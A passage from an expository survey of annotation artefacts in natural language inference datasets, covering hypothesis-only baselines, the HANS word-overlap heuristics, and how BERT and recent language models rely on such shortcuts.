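| "opposing", entailment | 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| an imaginary common word, neutral | 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 20 |

"Opposing" fails the test and "sleeping" passes easily. The imaginary word has the highest z of all, although a ranking by PMI would put it near the bottom. SNLI has many real words like it. Of these, "for" and "to", which are common in purpose clauses, have the highest z for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

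### When a correlation counts as an artefact

A statistical test can show that a correlation between a word and a label is real, but not that it is a fault in the data. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, such a correlation is always a fault. They reason that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine, so no single word should carry information about the label. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and they count every significant departure from it as an artefact.

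They also worked out the effect of slight bias in writers. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer draws from a balanced supply of possible items. Whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the writer discards the item with probability r and tries again. Among the items that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is then 1 / (2 − r). That share is 50% with no bias, 67% when r is one half, and 100% when r is 1.

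The formula for the bias does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more data from the same writers does not change the bias. It only makes weak biases easier to detect and, presumably, easier for a model to learn. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their test on about a quarter of SNLI, they detected bias in far fewer words.

The word "animal" is a hard case for their strict standard. Liu and colleagues found that 68.5% of the hypotheses containing "animal" in SNLI's training data are entailments. But "animal" does follow from "dog", and general words are true of more scenes than specific ones, so even writers with no particular habits would probably use them more often in entailments. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting such items from the training data could stop a model from learning that dogs are animals, and they suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead.

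The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes the inference from the cue. Inferring "animal" from "dog" depends on the premise, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains "animal" will be wrong when the premise is about a man reading. Gardner and colleagues' condition makes sense as a rule for building tests, because a balanced test would reveal that the model relies on the cue. It is less convincing as an account of which correlations come from annotators' habits and which come from the language itself.

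### Easy and Hard items

To test how much the leading models relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an Easy set, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard set containing the rest. They then trained three strong models on the ordinary training data, including the premises.

| Model | SNLI, all items | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
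| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

All three models did at least 20 points worse on the Hard items. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated their ability. Later models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues found that BERT scored 90.5% on the full SNLI test set and 80.3% on the same Hard set, while RoBERTa scored 91.7% and 82.7%.

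The gap probably exaggerates the models' dependence on cues. Some Easy items would be simple for anyone. For example, it takes very little reasoning to see that "Nobody is outside" contradicts every caption about people in a park. The Hard set probably has more than its share of doubtful labels, because a label that doesn't fit the hypothesis is difficult to predict from it. DIIN also could not have scored 72.7% on the Hard set by copying fastText, which gets every Hard item wrong by definition.

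Hard items also contain artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves a set in which "no" appears mostly in neutral items and entailments. The word then predicts that an item is not a contradiction, and a model trained on Hard items alone could learn this reversed cue.

Liu and colleagues built a stricter version, in which an item counts as hard only if every strong pattern in its hypothesis indicates a wrong label. In one hard item, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The gold label is entailment, although "no" is associated with contradiction and "his way" with neutral. The label looks wrong, since a bare chest isn't necessarily hairless. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on the hard items in SNLI's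 test set and 98.9% on those whose strong patterns all indicated the right label.

### Whether a low hypothesis-only score clears a dataset

After 2018, researchers began to use hypothesis-only models to check new datasets. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can pass this check and still contain an easy shortcut. They made three copies of every SNLI item, one with each label, and replaced the premise of each copy with the name of its label. Each hypothesis then occurred equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model could do no better than chance, but a model also given the premise could read the answer from it.

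A premise-only model would catch that trick, so they designed another that neither kind of model can detect. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
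| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word on its own reveals nothing, while the pair reveals everything.

Feng and colleagues then looked for cues of this sort in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. When they added one word, the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. For one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the hypothesis-only model answered entailment. Adding the noun "camera" changed the answer to contradiction, apparently because people in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. That answer is correct because the full premise says that the boy is smiling, but the model reached it without that information.

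### Whether models that see the premise ignore it

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model can get many items right without the premise, but it doesn't show that a model trained on both sentences doesn't use the premise, because that is a different model with better information during training.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training on data with artefacts to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A student who sees only half of each example has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees everything may still learn the task properly. On SNLI, their hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 70% and the version with premises scored 91%, so the second model must have been using the premise on many items. Items where the hypothesis alone points to the right answer are more interesting, because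 a model could ignore the premise there and still be correct.

Srikanth and Rudinger chose 300 SNLI items that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly. One of them rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and the other checked the result without seeing the labels. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still answer contradiction, which is now wrong.

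| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa got 73% of the edited items right, well below its 91% on the ordinary test but clearly too high for a model that ignored the premise. Its weakest result was on hypotheses written as neutral, which contain added details. It usually failed to answer "entailment" for these even when the new premise supported the details, as one would expect if it still gave some weight to cues. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 items for each pair of labels. The title's "they don't" is right if it means that the model doesn't ignore the premise completely, and Srikanth and Rudinger say that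 it overcomes the artefacts in many cases but not all.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) devised a test that needs no rewriting and covers far more items. They took the items that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which should make the pair neutral. They then counted how often the model's answer changed. They also checked 50 of the new pairs from each dataset by hand, and the model's original answer was no longer right for any of the MultiNLI or RTE pairs.

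In a test of twelve fine-tuned models, those trained on RTE changed their answer in 97% to 100% of cases when a swap made the premise irrelevant, while those trained on MultiNLI did so in only 46.9% to 81.8%. Hypothesis-only models also did much better on MultiNLI, reaching 61.7%, than on RTE, where they beat the majority baseline by about ten points. This fits the idea that stronger cues in the data lead models to neglect the premise more. But the link doesn't always hold. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, models given only part of the input scored up to 98.5%, yet models given all of it passed the swapping test almost perfectly.

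The MultiNLI result may overstate how much models ignore the premise. The earlier tests with Wikipedia sentences showed that models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI tend to label unrelated sentences as contradictions, because annotators assumed that both sentences described one situation. A model that still answers "contradiction" after the swap may therefore be responding to the new premise being unrelated to the hypothesis. The published rates combine entailments and contradictions, so they don't show how often this happened. This explanation doesn't apply when a model keeps answering "entailment".

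Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because of the same assumption. Neutral was the right label for only 70% of 50 swapped SNLI pairs, since many captions mention a man or a woman whom the reader has to take as the same person. The two studies therefore can't be compared on the same data. The swapping test also misses other shortcuts, such as judging entailment by shared words. A model that does this would pass because random sentences share few words.

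Prompted models can show the problem too. Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 different numbers of solved MultiNLI examples. It changed its answer after 92.9% of the swaps with no examples, 66.0% with three (one for each label) and 62.0% with nine, although its ordinary accuracy improved. GPT-3 may have picked up the cues from the examples, but nine are very few to learn from. Another possibility, suggested by Elazar and colleagues, is that it had seen MultiNLI during training and memorised labels.

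### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models now do much of the writing that crowdworkers used to do. To test whether their hypotheses contain similar artefacts, Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. In a sample of 300 pairs, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. They then trained hypothesis-only BERT models on each set.

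| Hypotheses written by | Accuracy of a model trained on the same set | Accuracy of a model trained on SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI's crowdworkers | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 2 | 91% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 88% |

The hypotheses from all three language models revealed far more about their labels than the crowdworkers' did. The strangest result is in the last row, where a classifier trained on the crowdworkers' hypotheses predicted labels more accurately for GPT-4's hypotheses than for new ones by the crowdworkers. GPT-4 seems to have used the same strategies more consistently. Its entailments often use "person" and "outdoors", its neutral hypotheses add friends and enjoyment, and its contradictions put people in water. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions, including "Two women are swimming in a pool", written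 for a caption about two women hiking.

Many of the giveaway words came from the prompt, such as "sitting" and "couch", which signal contradiction in Mistral's data, and "catch", which signals neutral in Llama's. This makes it a little more plausible that the example in the prompt also influenced the crowdworkers, though language models are known to copy from prompts and people may not.

*Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the old procedure with expert writers. The team took 31 sentences from abstracts of papers on category theory, a branch of mathematics. Three members each wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory sentence for every one, making 279 pairs. To check whether models judged by the hypothesis alone, the team replaced every premise with "Right adjoints preserve limits" and gave the pairs to four language models. The models answered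 "neutral" between 96% and 100% of the time, and de Paiva and colleagues concluded that current models are less prone to judging by the hypothesis.

That is good evidence about those four models, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses lack cues, because the models weren't trained on this dataset's hypotheses and so had little chance to learn its writers' habits. Finding such cues would require training a classifier on the hypotheses, and 279 are probably too few. One of the published contradictions just changes "is considered" to "is not discussed", which is another example of a writer using negation to create a contradiction.

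The most determined attempt to keep the cues out is *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,160 items about Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5.2 wrote the items and native speakers checked them. After a pilot version showed the familiar ties between words and labels, the researchers banned simple negation in contradictions, words like "might" in neutral hypotheses, and the replacement of a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", in entailments. The hypotheses for one premise could differ in length by at most four words. Finally, the researchers discarded or rewrote every item that a word-based classifier or a strong NLI model labelled correctly. Only 2.1% of 23,712 candidates survived the first round.

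Chomphooyod and colleagues tested the result by showing two language models the hypotheses alone. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of their answers for each label that were right with the share of that label's items they found, were between 21% and 29%. The researchers compared this with 33.3% for random guessing and took it as a sign that the data was robust. But a model that always gives the same answer would score only about 17% if the labels were balanced, so the low scores may just mean that the models answered "neutral" to most hypotheses. As with the mathematical data, nobody trained a classifier on the hypotheses to look for cues.

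Simple rules still worked to some extent on SEA-NLI, which has a normal part and a hard part. A rule that calls the longest hypotheses entailments, the middle ones contradictions and the shortest neutral scored 39% on the normal part and 54% on the hard part. The researchers attribute the higher score to the hard part having more entailments than other labels. This length pattern is the reverse of SNLI's, where entailments are short and neutral hypotheses are long. A similar rule based on how many words the premise and hypothesis share scored 54% on the normal part and 40% on the hard part.

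## Word overlap between the sentences as a shortcut to "entailment"

A hypothesis-only model cannot use cues that depend on comparing the premise with the hypothesis. The simplest such cue is word overlap, since a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is usually labelled "entailment". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described three versions of this shortcut, which they called heuristics. They also built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set on which a model that relies on any of the three is bound to fail.

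### Three nested heuristics

The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails every hypothesis made up only of words from the premise, in any order. The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails every unbroken string of words within it. The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails every complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

| Heuristic | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
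| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" entails "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

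In the sentence about the senator, the words "the lawyer danced" appear consecutively, but "the lawyer" is the object of "near" and the senator is the one who danced. In the sentence about the actor, "the actor slept" is a complete clause, but "if" leaves open whether it is true.

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence consists of words from the premise. A model that uses the broad overlap heuristic will therefore fail on all three kinds of item. To tell the heuristics apart, McCoy and colleagues made sure no hypothesis in the overlap items was a subsequence of its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence items was a constituent.

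### Why MultiNLI rewards the shortcut

McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs to which each heuristic applies. The broader categories include the narrower ones.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share in support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

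A model can get 133 of the 261 counterexamples right without giving up the overlap heuristic. In these pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so the model can add the rule "contradiction if only the premise has a negation" and use the heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs, out of 392,702, that neither rule explains, such as the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

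Pairs with complete overlap make up only about 0.6% of the training set, so the strict heuristic can't account for much of a model's accuracy on MultiNLI. The counts show that a model loses almost no accuracy by adopting it. A looser version, in which more shared words make entailment more likely, would apply to many more pairs.

The pattern probably arose because crowdworkers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they wrote entailed hypotheses, as Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. Language models do something similar. In the Southeast Asian dataset that GPT-5.2 wrote for Chomphooyod and colleagues, a rule that predicted the label from word overlap alone reached an F1 of 57% before the researchers filtered the items.

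### Thirty templates

A program generated the sentence pairs in HANS from 30 templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs "The [noun 1] by the [noun 2] ran" with "The [noun 2] ran". Each template yielded 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments.

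Templates let McCoy and colleagues control for other cues. A model could reject "The book read the student" as following from "The student read the book" just because books don't read, so the researchers chose nouns that could plausibly fill either role. They also chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction an item requires, so that a model trained on MultiNLI would be able to handle them. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly recognise this if its training data contained "believed" only with a person as its object.

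HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but the actor may have done so. If a model was trained on three labels, its "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### Four models that almost always answered "entailment"

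McCoy and colleagues trained DAM, ESIM, SPINN and BERT on MultiNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them into phrases according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS, entailment correct | Non-entailment, overlap items | Non-entailment, subsequence items | Non-entailment, constituent items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
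| DAM | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% are more informative than scores near it. A model that guessed at random would be right about half the time, whereas these models wrongly labelled nearly every non-entailed item as "entailment".

BERT's few successes were uneven. Given a sentence like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", it recognised 39% of the time that "The actor saw the doctor" does not follow. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Given a sentence like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it recognised about half the time that the doctor might not have resigned, but never that the lawyer might not have danced.

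People found HANS harder than MultiNLI too. The 95 crowdworkers who passed control questions averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. Some HANS sentences are known to mislead readers, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", in which "the doctors" at first looks like the object of "presented".

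But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both kinds of item, scoring 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. Someone who judged by shared words would make mistakes almost entirely on the non-entailed items, so the heuristics can't explain the crowdworkers' errors.

### Whether the data or the architecture is at fault

McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to MultiNLI. In earlier tests, BERT had been good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. It therefore seemed to have the grammatical information needed to reject entailment when the subject and object were swapped, but training on MultiNLI did not seem to have taught it to use that information for inference.

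To test this, they generated another 30,000 items from the same 30 templates, equal to about 8% of MultiNLI, and added them to the training data. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM at least 99%, so their architectures had not been the obstacle. BERT's MultiNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. DAM still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap items, because its architecture ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from its reverse.

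A model could also reach 100% by memorising which template goes with which label. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments. In each one, they left six of the templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six.

| Withheld items | BERT without added data | BERT with the other templates added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-object swaps (non-entailment) | 0% | 100% |
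| "Probably the artists saw the authors", so they did (non-entailment) | 8% | 84% |
| "Unless the senators ran, …", so they ran (non-entailment) | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, …", so the banker ran (entailment) | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists", so the tourists supported the authors (entailment) | 100% | 0% |

The result for swaps is encouraging, since BERT classified every one correctly without having trained on any HANS-like swaps. The results in the last two rows are discouraging. Before the extra training, BERT was right about the entailed passives, though perhaps only because it labelled everything "entailment". The added data included passives that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did, and BERT appears to have learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

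The benefit also carried over only partly to other material. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on comparisons of the form "X is not more nasty than Y", where the hypothesis swaps X and Y. On non-entailed pairs, the added data raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The training data explain much of the original failure, but adding counterexamples doesn't guarantee that a model learns the rule behind them.

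### One hundred copies of BERT

A single training run is weaker evidence about a model than it appears from these figures. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small output layer.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
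| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all non-entailed overlap items | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so the doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Non-entailed passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, all non-entailed subsequence items | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, all non-entailed constituent items | 3% | 13% | 24% |

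BERT's 0% on swaps in the original HANS test was therefore within the normal range but worse than average. If a researcher compares two training methods with one run each, a difference of 30 points on the overlap items could be luck. MultiNLI scores don't show which run is better, because all 100 runs were within 1.2 points of one another.

McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute the spread to the many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, with small chance differences in training deciding which one a model reaches. Later work suggests that the runs fall into distinct groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that did well on HANS's overlap items and those that did badly had settled in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between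 them.

The 100 runs also provide some evidence that the shortcut matters outside HANS's artificial sentences. All of them misclassified the same 526 of the 9,815 items in MultiNLI's development set, and some of these items have high word overlap without being entailments. In one, the premise is that a man left the horse Whitebelly behind and borrowed Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses.

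### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues set out two explanations for BERT's failure. BERT may lack the necessary grammatical information, in which case it should need many examples of each construction. Alternatively, it may have that information, but training on MultiNLI does too little to make BERT use it. A few examples of one construction should then help with others as well.

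They took MultiNLI sentences and swapped the subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The original sentence was the premise, and the altered one was a hypothesis that did not follow from it. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and trained BERT 15 times with each amount.

With 1,215 added pairs, average accuracy on non-entailed overlap items rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS's own swaps, 101 pairs brought accuracy to 53% and 405 pairs to 100%. Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added data did not contain, rising from 41% to 89% on sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". Adding pairs with scrambled words and random labels did not help, so the gains did not come just from BERT predicting entailment less often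 for odd sentences.

This supports the idea that BERT had unused knowledge, because a few hundred swaps are far too few to teach the grammar of relative clauses and prepositions. Passives were the exception. After training with 1,215 swaps, BERT scored 13% on non-entailed passives, and adding passive sentences instead of swaps gave 1%. The 30,000 HANS-like items brought BERT to 100% on passives, but since it failed on the withheld ones, it may have learned the templates rather than the construction.

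### Larger models after fine-tuning

BERT behaves the same way in recent experiments. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained it on MultiNLI ten times. It averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap items.

Much larger models can still show the pattern after fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on just 1,000 MultiNLI items, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label.

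| Model | MultiNLI matched (two labels) | HANS, entailment correct | HANS, non-entailment correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

These models do far better than BERT on the non-entailed items but still get more than half of them wrong. Gao and colleagues added an instruction to each training item not to answer "entailment" merely because the sentences share words, but this made little difference. When tested without the instruction, Llama scored 42.3% on non-entailed items and Qwen scored 43.4%. A special training objective worked somewhat better, but accuracy was still near 50% for both models.

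Training data written by a language model could make classifiers rely more on word overlap if the model repeats the premise more than people do. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy on MultiNLI and used it to write about 1.8 million new items. They then took classifiers trained on different amounts of MultiNLI, from none to all of it, and trained them on up to 73,080 of the new items.

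In the synthetic data, the hypothesis used only words from the premise in 3.9% of entailments, compared with 1.6% in MultiNLI. But this complete overlap was also more common with the other labels, so it was hardly a more reliable cue for entailment. About 92% of pairs with complete overlap were entailments in the synthetic data, compared with 90% in MultiNLI.

Zhang and Pavlick expected accuracy to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. This clearly happened for only one of the six starting points, a classifier already trained on 20,000 MultiNLI items. In most settings, adding original MultiNLI data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding synthetic data did.

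Their control experiment is more decisive. They selected synthetic items so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other item did. Training on these items drove accuracy towards zero on the HANS items that have overlap but no entailment. This is direct evidence that a link between overlap and entailment in the training data can cause the failures on HANS, and that the models are not just reacting to its unusual sentences.

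### Prompted models

The scores below are for models that were not fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Results for GPT-4o come from Min, Yang and Wein, and those for the other models come from *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Solved examples in prompt | MultiNLI | HANS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | None | 91% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 86.3% | 76.2% |
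| Qwen3-235B | Three | 88.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 82.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Three | 84.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 72.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three | 75.9% | 69.9% |

Larger models tend to do better, as Madaan and colleagues also found for Llama and Mistral models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for the small Gemma 3 1B, barely above chance. Memorised test items are probably not the main reason for the higher scores, because Madaan and colleagues found almost nothing from HANS in the training text of two models they had built themselves.

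These overall scores don't show whether a model does worse on the non-entailed items, which is what HANS was designed to reveal. A score of 76% could come from a model that, like the crowdworkers, gets about three quarters of each label right, or from one that gets every entailment right and 52% of the rest. If GPT-4o were right about every entailment, its 82% would mean 64% on the non-entailed items. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 69.6% overall, almost the same as with three examples in the prompt, but it got 99.9% of the entailed items right and only 39.2% of the non-entailed ones.

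A change in the overall score can be just as hard to interpret. Min, Yang and Wein gave GPT-4o each sentence along with a text-form diagram of its meaning. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. They concluded that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment", which helps on HANS.

No HANS scores appear to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026, and none split by label and construction for any recent model that reasons at length before answering. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models on HANS and on two sentence-rewriting tasks in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. Results varied widely between models, and training on code explained the differences better than size did. Asking for intermediate steps improved accuracy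 on items like the examples in the prompt, but often lowered it on items where a surface rule failed. These findings may not hold for the models of 2026, which have had much more training in reasoning.

### Several cues at once

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, for the overlap shortcut using ordinary MultiNLI items. They selected 3,000 items with high overlap, 1,000 with each label, and 3,000 with low overlap.

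| GPT-5.1's answers | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| Low overlap | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |

Although the labels were balanced, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" about 11 points more often when overlap was high. This bias is mild compared with that of BERT, which almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. Doubtful labels may explain part of it, since a neutral hypothesis that repeats most of the premise is often close to an entailment.

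Sun and colleagues suspected that models unaffected by one cue might still be affected by several together. They built 6,000 items with five features that each made GPT-5.1 more likely to answer "entailment": high word overlap, high similarity in meaning, a hypothesis much shorter than the premise, a word such as "might", and a man in a job that mostly men do. Each item in a second set of 6,000 had three of the five features. The labels were balanced in both sets.

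| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with extended reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with extended reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |

All four models did much worse with five cues, and they made far more mistakes on neutral items and contradictions than on entailments. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the cues reinforce one another. They also found that cues can partly cancel out when they favour different labels, as high similarity in meaning and low word overlap do. Gemma 3 27B scored 74.3% on SNLI items with both features, compared with 73.6% and 71.5% on items with only one.

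The five-cue scores probably overstate the problem, because many of the labels are debatable. In the neutral items, the premise describes someone with a name like Alex and a job like constable, and the hypothesis begins with "He". The label is neutral because the premise does not say that Alex is a man. But SNLI and MultiNLI annotators assumed that the two sentences describe the same situation, and on that assumption "he" refers to Alex. A model that read every neutral item this way and got everything else right would score 67%. Debatable labels would also help to explain why extended reasoning added 17 points to GPT-5.1's score with three cues but only about one point with five, because more reasoning does not settle a disagreement about what the label should be.

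The pronoun cannot explain the errors on contradictions, so those errors are better evidence that the cues mislead models. But some of the contradiction items are also hard to judge. In one, Avery promises to organise holiday meals only if 30 food boxes arrive by a certain date, and the warehouse receives 11. The hypothesis is that he "perhaps organized holiday meals" after delivering 30 boxes by that date. The pair is labelled a contradiction, but the premise does not give the number of boxes Avery himself delivered.

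## Whether models know which words entail which

When a hypothesis replaces one of the premise's words, the right label depends on how the two words are related. A model that judges by word overlap treats "dog" and "animal" as just different words. The table gives examples for plain sentences without negation, such as "A couple drinking wine".

| Word in premise | Word in hypothesis | Relation | Label |
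| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| champagne | wine | Hyponym, then hypernym | Entailment |
| wine | champagne | Hypernym, then hyponym | Neutral |
| sad | unhappy | Synonyms | Entailment |
| saxophone | electric guitar | Mutually exclusive | Contradiction |

To get all of these right, a model must detect that the words are related, since "wine" and "table" would need a different answer. It must identify which word is more general, because "champagne" entails "wine" but not the reverse. It must also distinguish hypernyms from synonyms, which entail each other, and from words that rule each other out, such as "saxophone" and "electric guitar". Both are instruments, but SNLI's annotators would assume that the man in the picture is holding only one.

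### Why similarity gives no direction

Language models represent a word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

A symmetric similarity measure gives the same score when its two inputs are swapped, so "dog" is exactly as similar to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog". Diera and Scherp (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* that such a measure therefore cannot capture the direction of a relation. Similarity is also bad at detecting opposites. "Happy" and "sad" both appear with "person", "feeling" and "day", so their vectors can be close even though the words contradict each other.

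Researchers have tried measures that do have a direction, based on the idea that a general word can appear wherever a more specific one can. In its simplest form, a measure called WeedsPrec is the share of one word's contexts in which the other word also occurs:

WeedsPrec(x, y) = contexts shared by x and y / contexts of x

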